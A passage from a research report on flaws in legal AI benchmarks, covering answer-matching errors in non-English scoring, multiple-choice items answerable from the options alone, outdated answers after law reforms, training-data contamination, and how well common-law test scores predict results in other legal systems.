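Benchmark flaws can also lower scores, and in languages other than English the scoring program is often the cause. An earlier release of Multi-Legal-Bench reported that models could hardly classify Czech decisions without examples. Its list of accepted answers contained *usneseni* (a procedural order) without its accent. The program compared answers letter by letter, so it rejected the correct spelling, *usnesení*, which five of the seven models used.

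The error understated accuracy by up to 90 points. After Ovcharov corrected the program, scores on the Czech task rose from 0.3–74.8% to 69.8–93.1%. Three worked examples had seemed to raise scores by 35.8 points on average, but after the correction they lowered scores by 1.9 points. The examples probably just taught the models to leave out the accent.

The same kind of mistake has distorted tests outside law. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. One widely used scoring program treats a comma as a thousands separator and a point as a decimal mark, so it reads a French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2.

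Correcting the number format raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and repairing the questions added another 8.4. Some translations had changed the problem, for instance by turning "Tuesday" into "Thursday". The English score rose too, by 2 points, which left a gap between the two languages of 1.2 points, or three questions. A legal benchmark that asks about deadlines, fines or inheritance shares could easily have both kinds of error.

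A program that extracts answers from model responses can fail far more often in one language than in another. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the program could not find an answer in 97.99% of one small model's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. A program that also recognised Korean phrases such as "the correct answer is B" cut the failure rate to below 15% for every model.

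Lenient scoring has its own risks. Ignoring accents is safe when the answers come from a short list and remain distinct without them. It is unsafe for free text in languages where accents or tone marks distinguish words, as in Vietnamese. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a speech-recognition benchmark for African languages, preserves such marks because removing them gives models credit for words they did not identify. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), which tests nutrition knowledge in Indonesian, reports that a scoring routine designed for English turned "vitamin A" into "vitamin" because it deleted the articles "a", "an" and "the".

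### Choosing an answer with the question hidden

The questions in UA-JudgeExam, the Ukrainian judges' exam, do not contain the answers, but the options alone can help a model find the right one because most are complete statements of law. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each of the 11,990 items and told it to choose the one most likely to be correct. He ran each item eight times, with the options in random order. The model was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

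The weakness is concentrated in some of the items. Haiku never answered 3,517 items correctly, but it answered 1,419 correctly all eight times. Guessing would be expected to get only about 0.2 items in the whole set right all eight times.

Simple tricks don't explain the score. Always choosing the longest option gives 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words gives 30.1%. Ovcharov also checked whether the correct options were copied from legislation, by searching for the beginning of each option in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws. The search found exactly one of the four options in 19.6% of items, and that option was correct 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov multiplies these figures to report an overall accuracy of 12.8%, which is below chance.

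That figure counts every other item as wrong, but Haiku always had to choose an option. Someone who used the search and guessed on the remaining 80.4% of items would score about 33%, so copying could explain a good part of the effect. However, Haiku and Sonnet did not clearly do better on items whose correct option appears word for word in a law, but this comparison covered only about 200 items.

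### Does removing the easy items help?

The obvious fix is to delete the items that a model can answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov deleted every item that Haiku got right from the options alone in at least five of eight tries, which happens by luck only 2.7% of the time, and a few items with too many unreadable replies. Haiku's option-only score on the remaining 8,128 of 11,990 items was 20.4%, so by this measure it could no longer answer them from the options alone.

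Stronger models could still answer many of the items left after filtering without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 got 51.5% of them right from the options alone. The filter did remove some of the worst items, since GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on a sample of those it rejected. Combining the two figures gives an estimated score of about 60% on the full set, which would mean that filtering lowered GPT-5.6's option-only score by only 8 or 9 points.

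A second explanation for high option-only scores is position. Some models prefer a particular letter, and the correct answer is A in 29% of the remaining items. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated what each model would score from its preference alone:

habit = q_A × g_A + q_B × g_B + q_C × g_C + q_D × g_D

For each letter, q is the share of the model's answers that are that letter, and g is the share of items where it is correct. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, so its habit score is about 0.92 × 0.29 plus small amounts for C and D, or 28.7%. Its actual option-only score was 29.2%, so it gained only half a percentage point from the content of the options. Without the correction, it would appear to recognise correct options.

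The table shows the results for seven models on the 8,128 items (in %).

| Model | Question hidden | Habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 24.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used as the filter) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

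Of the 18 models not used in the filtering, only the top four had a large excess. Ovcharov found no sign that they had memorized the published exam.

Ovcharov also removed the effect of position habits without estimating them, by putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn for 400 items. If a model ignores the options' content, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, however strongly it favours one letter. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last, but its four scores added up to 143%. GPT-5.6's added up to 201%, an average of about 50%. Amazon's Nova Pro reached 109%, which is within the range of chance.

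The filtering result comes from one exam and one filtering model. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different developers, which would remove more items. But some of the items that a strong model can answer without the question are those whose law it knows best, so a strict filter may also remove much of the ordinary legal knowledge from the test.

### Why rewriting the wrong options overshoots

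If wrong options stand out because they don't sound like real law, a benchmark builder could replace them with true statements of law. Ovcharov did this for 197 items, using correct answers of similar type and length from other questions in the same field. Sonnet 4.6's score when shown only the options fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

This happened because Ovcharov picked replacements similar to the hidden question, so the three new wrong options resembled one another and the correct one stood out. Models then tended to choose one of the three similar options. When Ovcharov instead picked statements similar to the correct answer, the resemblance among the options was still a clue, but it pointed toward the correct answer.

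A score of 16.8% is less exploitable than one of 38.6%, though Ovcharov considers them equally exploitable because a test-taker could do the opposite of what the model suggests. With four options, someone who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would be right only 27.7% of the time (83.2 / 3). The rewritten set is still not neutral, since its options lead models towards wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

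Using a language model to write the wrong options can create other problems. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with wrong options written by a model. MMLU-Pro lowered scores as intended, but it also contained implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer. Law questions are especially likely to have more than one correct answer, because a statement that is wrong as a general rule may be correct under an exception.

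### Why the Swiss exams show no such effect

Ovcharov ran the same test on the 1,655 four-option items in *LEXam*, the collection of Zurich law exams. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% with the question hidden, which is about chance. With the question shown, they scored 64.2% and 80.8%, respectively.

The Swiss options, such as "i and iii", only refer to statements listed in the question, so with the question hidden, a model has no legal content to recognise. The longest Swiss option has 33 characters, and about 60% of the Ukrainian options are longer.

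The comparison covers only two exams, but the explanation follows almost from logic alone. The original Japanese bar-exam questions also ask about combinations of statements, so they should have little of this weakness. Benchmark builders can copy the format by moving the four statements of an ordinary question into its text and asking for the correct combination, but partly correct answers then earn no credit.

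### Is recognising valid law a form of legal knowledge?

A defender of the Ukrainian exam could reply that picking the one true statement of law out of four requires knowing the law. In the item about children under 14, for example, only someone who knows the Civil Code would see that "various everyday transactions" is wrong.

But the other two wrong options in the same item, disposing of a bank deposit in one's own name and exercising property rights in intellectual property, are also real rights, which Article 32 of the Civil Code gives to people aged 14 to 17. A model that knows the code can therefore rule out only one of the four options, and it needs the child's age to choose among the other three. The item tests knowledge of the code even without its question, but it tests whether the model can apply the code to a person only if the model has to use the age.

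*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) provides some evidence in defence of multiple-choice tests. It examines the reasoning that models wrote while answering general-knowledge questions from the options alone. Some of it relied on superficial clues, such as a number that looked different from the others. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed the question and answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time on a school science test and 77% on MMLU. When they answered incorrectly, it matched 9% and 13% of the time. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and the paper did not analyse law exams specifically.

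On the same 400 Ukrainian items, GPT-5.6 scored about 96% with the question shown and Sonnet 4.6 about 74%. GPT-5.6's lead fell only from 22 points to 18 when the question was hidden and the models saw just the answer options. Much of that lead may therefore come from better knowledge of Ukrainian law, which is a legitimate thing to measure. But the high option-only scores weaken the exam as evidence that a model can apply rules to facts, because a model can answer half of the items without seeing any facts.

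Nobody has given Ukrainian lawyers the answer options without the questions. If the lawyers also scored around 50%, the effect would be a normal feature of this type of exam, and comparing models with human candidates would be fairer than it looks now.

### Checks a builder can run

Most of these checks need only a short program or a few thousand cheap model calls.

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
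|---|---|---|
| Keyword scan | Search the start of each input for the label names, task by task | A score well above the majority baseline |
| Masking | Hide the label names, confirm that the scan now fails, and retest several models of different strength | A large fall, or a new ranking |
| Courts behind the labels | Count which court issued the documents under each label | One court supplies nearly all of a label |
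| Answer matching | Score every response with a strict and a lenient rule, and read a sample of rejected answers in each language | The two scores differ widely, or one language has far more rejections |
| Hidden question | Show only the options, with the correct one in each position in turn | The four accuracies add up to much more than 100% |
| Reconstructed question | Ask the model to guess the hidden question, and let a lawyer compare the guess with the original | Correct answers with wrong guesses |
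| Changed fact | Alter one fact so that a different option becomes correct | The model keeps its old answer |

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses the fourth check. The team added a lenient rule after its strict one rejected responses that contained an answer, and reports results under both.

BenchMarker has models guess the question from the answer options, and treats an item as flawed only if they find the right answer from the options but guess the wrong question. A language model can compare the guessed and real questions at scale. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, but those items came from general tests, so a legal benchmark needs its own sample checked by lawyers.

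Changing a fact in the case is the most direct way to test whether a model uses the case. For the Ukrainian item, the question could become what a 15-year-old may do that a 13-year-old may not. The correct answer would then change from minor everyday transactions to the bank deposit. The option on intellectual-property rights would also become correct, so both versions need a different option in its place. Writing such pairs takes a lawyer's time, so a builder might start with the items that strong models answer correctly without seeing the question.

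A builder should repeat the hidden-question check for every model added to the leaderboard. Answers can change even when a model is nominally the same. When Ovcharov ran Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 through a different provider, about one answer in 15 changed, but their total scores moved by no more than 0.2 points. Totals are therefore more reliable than results on single items, and a builder who deletes items after one run will delete some by chance.

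## What happens when the law changes or the questions are public?

A question can pass every check in the previous section and still become unreliable after its release. If the legislature amends a statute in a way that changes the correct answer, a model that applies the current law is marked wrong. A model can also gain marks by reproducing an answer that appeared with the question in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

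### Three dates behind every answer

Whether a model's answer counts as correct depends on three dates: the day the examiners set the question, the day whose law the official answer applies, and the day the model's training data ends (its cutoff). The first two are usually the same, because examiners normally ask about current law. They differ when a question describes older events, since courts generally apply the law in force at the time.

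Japan's reform of the law of obligations, the part of the Civil Code on contracts and other claims, shows how a change in the law can make a correct answer wrong. If a borrower owed interest but the parties had not agreed on a rate, the old code set it at 5% a year. The reformed code, in force since April 2020, initially set it at 3%. Suppose a 2016 bar exam contained the statement "A lent B one million yen at interest without agreeing on a rate, so B owes 50,000 yen for the first year". The official answer would be "true", but for a loan made just after the reform, B would owe 30,000 yen and the statement would be false.

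A model whose training data ends in 2019 would get the mark for an answer that would mislead a borrower today, and a model with newer training data could lose the mark for giving today's correct answer. Adding the year of the loan to the statement would solve the problem, because interest that began to run before the reform keeps the old rate.

JBE-QA, the Japanese set of true/false statements, covers the exams from 2015 to 2024, so five of its ten years predate the Civil Code reform. Cao and colleagues record the exam year of each of the 1,998 Civil Code statements, but the prompt they describe omits it. In describing how they built the set, they do not mention checking old answers against the new code. The effect is probably limited, since the reform kept many old rules and did not change family law. The problem also affects training, since *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The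 Japanese Bar Examination* trained GPT-4.1 on exams starting in 2019, the last year under the old code.

Thai data give an idea of how quickly benchmark answers go out of date. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the 3,729 Civil and Commercial Code questions in the same team's earlier benchmark with current law. After two years, 2.3% of the cited texts were out of date, including the article on the minimum age for marriage. Of the Thai Supreme Court decisions the paper checked, which go back to 1935, 67.1% cite a provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed.

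The same team audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some official answers cite statutes, but only ten benchmarks, including JBE-QA, date every item, and only nine record which version of the statute the answer relies on. None lowers a model's score for using the wrong version.

### Models that keep applying the old rule

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that predict criminal judgments in China can follow a revised statute. It divides articles of criminal law into six components: who acts, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions and the sentence. It defines 31 kinds of revision, which widen or narrow an article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence.

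There are often no judgments under a newly revised article to serve as official answers. The team therefore checked whether each model's prediction changed or stayed the same after the revision, as it logically should. Suppose a revision limits an article on stealing vehicles to motor vehicles. A model that predicted a conviction for a bicycle thief under the old wording should now predict an acquittal, while its prediction for a car thief should stay the same.

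The five models ranged from older neural networks to large language models. They were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it had to change. The large language models adapted better than the others only to changes in the sentence. The good results on unchanged outcomes don't show that the models can adapt to revised law, because a model that ignored every revision would get all of those cases right.

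Chen and colleagues summarise LawShift as showing that models default to outdated legal concepts from their training data, which is one possible cause of their errors on revised law. Han and colleagues also found that every model did worse when a revision changed the law implicitly, through rephrasing, than when it did so explicitly. They suspect that the models match keywords, which could make a model miss a revision even if it had not memorised the old law.

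*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark on environmental penalties, takes a similar approach with real cases. Each case appears once with the original provision and once with a version that GPT-5.5 altered, and the model being tested must reason from the provision it is given. Some alterations leave the result unchanged, so a model cannot pass by always switching its answer.

The clearest evidence on real amendments comes from Germany. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses successive versions of six federal statutes. In one question, a tenant receives notice in February 2025 and objects by email. The email is valid because section 574b of the Civil Code has required only "text form" since 1 January 2025. Before then, the section required a written objection with a handwritten signature, so the email would have been invalid.

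Two models whose training data ends before 1 November 2024 answered 115 questions about legal amendments made after that date. Without any sources, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions have a yes or no answer, so random guessing would have done better. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question.

The two models also failed in different ways. The prompt told them to reply with a fixed sentence if they lacked the information to answer. Claude did so 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did. That reply counts as an error, just as a wrong answer does, but a lawyer who reads it at least knows to look the rule up.

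### Models that apply the new rule to old cases

Prior and colleagues also tested the reverse situation. In one question, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. That was unlawful at the time, but a change in force since 24 August 2017 allows it. On 113 questions of this kind, without sources, GPT-5.2 got 50% of the outcomes right, DeepSeek V3.2 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 35%.

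A much larger Chinese test found the same weakness. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court that decides a dispute in 2023 may still have to apply the old law to a guarantee given in 2016. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. A model reads the facts and the claim and names the provisions that apply. Its score for a case is:

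score = provisions with the right article and the right version / provisions cited by the model, the court or both

If the court relied on two articles of the old Contract Law, a model that names one of them and the Civil Code's counterpart to the other scores 0.5.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Depending on the model, 69–94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute applied. Yet when shown a single provision, the models correctly named the statute it came from 88–100% of the time, and all scored above 80% on questions about the transitional rules.

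A short reminder to consider when the events took place raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's at high effort from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from about 0.02 to 0.11. Huang and colleagues made this comparison only on old-law cases, so part of the gain could come from models leaning towards older law, which would lower their scores on new-law cases.

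The seemingly opposite results of LawShift and the Civil Code study are compatible if models favour whichever version of a law they have learned best. That is the old rule for an amendment passed last month, and probably the new one for a code in force since 2021.

### How many marks does the wrong version cost?

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested how changes in the law affect models' answers by giving 13 open-weight models the correct sections of law in two versions, the one in force when the court decided and the current one. Their 1,670 items come from Thai court decisions. In one item, a woman dies without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claims a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the act did not list siblings as eligible. A 2015 amendment added them, and a model that was given the current text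 awarded the sister the money.

On the Thai Bar Council's scale of 0 to 10, using the current text lowered scores by 0.25 points on items with amended sections and by 0.79 on items with repealed ones. Among the items with amended sections, scores fell by 0.45 points on average on the 428 where the amendment changed the relevant rule, and did not fall on the other 331. Some amendments changed only the wording. For example, the rule that spouses divide marital property equally on divorce now refers to "each spouse" instead of "the man and the woman", which does not change the answer.

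These averages are small because most verdicts do not depend on the version. Checking only section numbers would barely reveal the problem, since the models' citation score fell by 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale where the rule had changed. Using the decision date is also a simplification, because a court that decides in 2014 about events in 2010 often applies the law of 2010, so some of the "correct" texts may be too new.

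### Have the models already seen the questions?

Taiwan's state exams are public, and people discuss the answers online. If models had memorised the answers, they should do better on older exams than on exams held after their training ended. Chen and colleagues therefore compared accuracy by exam year.

| Model | Released | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 80.1 |
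| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 60.5 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

The scores are flat for these models and for the other nine. For the seven models released in 2025, this is weak evidence about contamination, because all or nearly all of the exams may predate the end of their training data. Their scores would then be flat whether they had memorised a share of every exam or nothing.

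The six models from 2024 are more informative. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so it cannot have seen the 2024 exams. It scored 66.1% on them and averaged 66.3% on the earlier ones. Given the number of questions, chance could move that difference by about two points either way. Memorising a question only helps if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, which happens about a third of the time. A two-point advantage would therefore mean GPT-4o had memorised about 6% of the older questions. A much larger share is unlikely, provided the exams were equally hard.

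Outdated answers could also hide some contamination, because memorised answers raise scores on old exams while amended laws lower them for models that know the current rule. The Thai rate of 2.3% in two years suggests that the effect of amended laws is small, and examiners reduce it further by usually avoiding very recent changes.

Chen and colleagues are more worried about the court judgments. Llama-Taiwan 8B got only 44.9% of the exam questions right, the second-lowest score of the 13 models. But when predicting judgments, it came within three months of the actual prison term in 56.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They infer that its training data contained many judgments and that it had memorised them. The model may instead have learned what sentences Taiwanese courts usually impose, which is legitimate knowledge. Testing it on judgments published after its release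 would help to separate these explanations.

In Multi-Legal-Bench, Ovcharov compared accuracy on 4,908 court decisions dated up to 2023 with accuracy on 1,099 from 2025 or later, within each task and label. All nine models did worse on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. The differences between models do not fit contamination as the explanation. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick have published cutoffs before 2025, so they cannot have seen any of the recent decisions, and they lost 2.4 and 2.1 points. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, lost the most, although memorisation should have helped it on both groups.

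The decisions probably changed over time. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained small language models on Ukrainian decisions from one of three periods between 2008 and 2026 and tested them on all three. Models trained on an earlier period did much worse on later ones. Comparisons by year therefore mix the effects of memorisation with those of changes in the documents, and only two of the nine models in Multi-Legal-Bench have training cutoffs that help separate the two. For this reason, Ovcharov says the result limits how much memorisation there can be but does not rule it out.

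The Thai team used a cleaner method, drawing two sets of about 500 items in the same way, then publishing one and keeping the other secret. The 13 open-weight models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.16 points out of 10. If a future model scores much higher on the public set, that set was very likely in its training data, because the two sets are equally hard and equally old.

### What do the remedies cost a small country?

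| Remedy | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date and statute version for every item | Answers that the law has overtaken | Contamination | A collection of old statute texts |
| New questions every year | Both, until the next models appear | Large margins of error in small exams | Exam papers, or lawyers' time |
| Unpublished questions | Contamination | Outdated answers | Running every model centrally |
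| Statute text in the prompt | Models with outdated knowledge | Contamination, and no test of what the model knows | A dated, searchable collection of statutes |

Adding a date to each question is the least work when the law changes. Exam papers are already dated, and a builder can put "answer under the law in force on this date" into every prompt. Recording the exact version of the law takes more work because it requires the old texts. Germany has no official machine-readable collection of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a private website, buzer.de. The Thai collection contains 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections, and a small country is unlikely to assemble one like it just for a benchmark.

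Renewing a benchmark with each year's exam suits countries with large exams. Taiwan's 2,727 multiple-choice questions from 2024 give a margin of error of about two percentage points. Greece's 47 or so written questions a year would give about 14 points on a pass rate, which is too wide to rank similar models. New questions also protect against training-data leakage only for a short time. The July 2024 Japanese bar exam, on which GPT-4.1 was tested, took place only weeks after that model's training data ended, and most models released since then could have been trained on it.

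Models can write additional questions, but lawyers still have to check them. Prior and colleagues generated 697 questions and kept 312 (45%) after review by two senior law students and a qualified lawyer. Some rejected questions rested on purely editorial amendments, and others had legally wrong answers. The number of amendments is also a limit. Even in Germany, the team found too few after November 2024 to build recent questions that combine several provisions.

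Secret questions work only if they were never public, so a small country can't protect its state exam by leaving the past papers out of a dataset. Lawyers would have to write new items, and one organisation would have to run every model. At the Thai team's prices, running 500 items costs about $870 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $67 for GPT-6.1 Sol, not counting the three LLM judges. Testing a model through its developer's service also sends the questions to the developer. The Thai team keeps another 672 items in reserve in case the secret set leaks, and its published files contain a marker string that developers can use to filter them out of training data.

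Giving a model the relevant law works well against outdated knowledge. Prior and colleagues built a system that reads the date in the question, discards every version of the law not in force on that day and gives the model the most relevant provisions. On amendments made after the knowledge cutoff, the share of correct outcomes rose from 24–40% to 83–87% with this system and to 47–63% with ordinary web search. On older cases, web search did noticeably worse the further back the facts lay, perhaps because search engines favour current texts.

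Even with the dated provisions supplied, DeepSeek V3.2 got only 44–50% of the outcomes right on the single-provision questions about older law. A test that supplies the text also doesn't measure what a model remembers, so a ministry choosing a chatbot that works without a legal database would still need the closed-book score. For a country the size of Greece, a realistic plan is to date every item, report the newest exam separately with its margin of error, and run each model both with and without the statute.

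## Do scores on common-law tests predict scores elsewhere?

Dated items, new exams and secret questions all cost money, so a ministry in a small country may ask whether an English-language test would do instead. Suppose model A gets 88% on an American bar exam and model B gets 80%. The ministry could draw three conclusions about its own country's law:

- A will beat B there too, so the order of the models carries over.
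- A will score about 88% there too, so the level carries over.
- A and B will find the same areas of law hard, so the pattern of topics carries over.

Scores on a common-law test can predict how models rank on a local exam without predicting their scores on it. If the local exam is harder, two models might both score 30 points lower and still finish in the same order.

### American exams and Chinese cases

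*LegalScope* (Han and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether models rank in the same order on common-law tests and elsewhere, though its automatic grader agreed poorly with practising lawyers. It tested 28 models on two kinds of work.

The first part has 861 exam questions with reference answers: 603 from the United States, 94 from China, 86 from the United Kingdom and 78 from Australia. One British question is which courts can give permission to appeal against a Court of Appeal decision (the Court of Appeal itself and the Supreme Court). A version of GPT-5.5 graded each answer from 0 to 4 against the reference.

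For the second part, the team picked out 138 legal issues that courts had decided in 56 Chinese judgments. Each issue became two prompts, one asking the model to defend the court's view and the other to attack it, for a total of 276. The model sees the facts but not the articles the court cited, and writes two paragraphs. The same grader gives 0 to 4 points for each of three things: whether the cited law fits the issue, whether the answer keeps to the assigned side and the supplied facts, and whether the conclusion follows.

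In one case, a patient suing over medical treatment asked for a second expert appraisal and the court refused. A good defence of the refusal names the conditions for a new appraisal, such as a serious procedural error in the first one, and explains that disliking the result is not enough. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B cited suitable law, but added that the experts had reviewed the patient's electrocardiogram, which the prompt did not mention. Its answer scored 4, 1 and 3 points, or 67 out of 100.

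The table shows how closely the models' average exam scores follow their average scores on the Chinese cases.

| Exam questions | Number | Average score | Correlation with Chinese case scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 603 | 74.0 | 0.820 |
| United Kingdom | 86 | 82.5 | 0.719 |
| Australia | 78 | 65.7 | 0.760 |
| All three (in English) | 767 | 74.1 | 0.813 |
| China | 94 | 60.2 | 0.788 |

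Scores on questions from American, British and Australian exams predicted how well 28 models would do on Chinese cases about as accurately as scores on Chinese exam questions did. This is the strongest evidence that results on common-law tests can carry over to other legal systems.

The small gap between 0.813 and 0.788 makes the English exams look slightly better than they should. Luck affects a model's average over 94 questions more than its average over 767, and that lowers the correlation. Resampling the models also gave a wide range for the Chinese figure, from 0.54 to 0.90. The result is weak evidence about language, because the case prompts test Chinese law more than legal Chinese. The grading rules accept answers in English, and the answer about the electrocardiogram is in English.

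### How much of this comes from the weak models?

The 28 models differ widely in ability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 45.6 on the exams and 31.6 on the cases, while GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting scored 88.0 and 92.8. GPT-5.5 would score higher than Llama 3.1 8B on almost any two tests, and every such easy comparison raises the correlation between them. For a buyer choosing among strong models, the correlation without the weak ones is more useful.

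| Models included | Number | Correlation between exams and cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 0.82 |
| All except Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.72 |
| Above 70 on the exams | 16 | 0.37 |
| Above 76 on the exams | 9 | 0.12 |

The first figure is Han and colleagues' own, and the other three are new calculations from the scores they publish for each model. The nine models with the best exam scores form 36 pairs. In 20 of these, the model with the better exam score also did better on the cases, compared with about 18 expected by chance. In 15 the order reversed, and one pair tied on the cases.

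The figure of 0.12 probably makes the exams look worse than they are. Leaving out weak models lowers a correlation even if the link between the two tests stays exactly the same, because the remaining models differ less and the random scatter matters more. A standard formula estimates this effect:

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation over all the models, r′ is the expected correlation in the narrower group, and u is the standard deviation of exam scores in that group divided by the standard deviation over all the models. The standard deviation is 4.1 points for the nine best models and 9.5 for all 28, so u is about 0.42. With r = 0.82, the formula gives r′ ≈ 0.5. The narrower range alone would therefore be expected to account for a little under half of the fall from 0.82 to 0.12.

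The correlation of 0.12 is also based on only nine models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.73. The true correlation among strong models could therefore be fairly strong or absent. Three of the nine are Google's Gemini Flash models, which all scored about 85 on the exams and 73 on the cases. The correlation among the other six is 0.62.

The automatic grader adds to the uncertainty. It gave the three Gemini models about 73 on the cases, but two Chinese lawyers who marked ten of the prompts gave them between 81 and 85. With the lawyers' marks for the cases, the correlation among the nine models is 0.27. Over all 28 models, the correlation is 0.70 when humans mark both the exams and the cases, or 0.56 without Llama 3.1 8B. The link between exams and cases is therefore not an artefact of using one automatic grader for both, although it is weaker with human marks.

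Han and colleagues also compared scores on the cases with scores on C-Eval, a general knowledge exam in Chinese. Across the 14 models with published C-Eval scores, the correlation was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.83 between the case scores and the Chinese law questions. When the team removed Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation for the law questions was still 0.62, but the one for C-Eval became −0.52. The strong C-Eval result had therefore depended on one weak model. The C-Eval scores came from roughly matching versions of the models, so the comparison is only exploratory, but it gives good reason to distrust any transfer result that rests on models of widely varying ability.

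Exam scores are worst at predicting how closely related models will compare on the cases. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exams, but Grok 4.5 scored 10 points higher on the cases. DeepSeek R1 scored 5.7 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on the exams but 1.5 points lower on the cases. The exam scores would have been little help to a firm deciding whether to upgrade.

### What can LegalBench still distinguish?

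The top scores on LegalBench, the main English-language test, are now also close together. *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, covers 149 models. On 1 October 2026 Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The tenth model had 86.86%. GPT-5, by then more than a year old, was 16th with 86.02%, ahead of the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, had 84.32%, so Google's best models gained only four points in about a year and a half.

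At a score of 88%, the margin of error is about two points on a test with 1,000 questions and 0.6 points on one with 10,000, so the first three places are tied for practical purposes. A gap of four or five points probably reflects a real difference, but in the skills LegalBench mostly tests, such as reading a contract clause.

The top models score within a narrow range on LegalBench, but they still fail most tasks in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which requires them to complete legal assignments using documents and spreadsheets. On 19 November 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27.08% of the tasks, and the next two passed 25.00%. These percentages match 13 and 12 passes out of 48 tasks, so the lead may be a single task. LegalBench scores are too close to the maximum to separate these models, and *HLAB-Vals-1.1* may have too few tasks to do so.

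Six models in LegalBench's top 30 also took part in LegalScope. (For GPT-5.5, the LegalScope scores are those at the high setting.)

| Model | LegalBench | LegalScope exams | Chinese cases, automatic grader | Chinese cases, two lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.9 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 86.0 | 74.4 | 81.7 | 72.9 |
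| GLM-5.3 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.5 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 70.8 |

The six models score within 2.4 points of one another on LegalBench, but on the Chinese cases they are spread over 21 points when the grader marks them and 12 points when the lawyers do. Grok 4.3 is last or joint last in every column, so LegalBench does identify the weakest model, but it is little help in ranking the other five. GLM-5.3 is fifth on LegalBench and second on the cases according to both the grader and the lawyers. Gemini 3 Flash is first on LegalBench, but on the cases the lawyers rank it first and the grader ranks it fifth.

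The overlap with BenGER, the German benchmark of exam cases, is smaller. Three of its systems are in LegalBench's top 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro (87.4%), GPT-5.4 (86.0%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (85.3%). Nagl and colleagues found the same order on the 581 cases from a law-student journal, with scores of 61.8, 60.4 and 58.7 points. Opus came first on their 15 new cases and was practically level with Gemini on the short questions. The match on the journal cases is weak evidence, because three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six.

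### Why the level does not carry over

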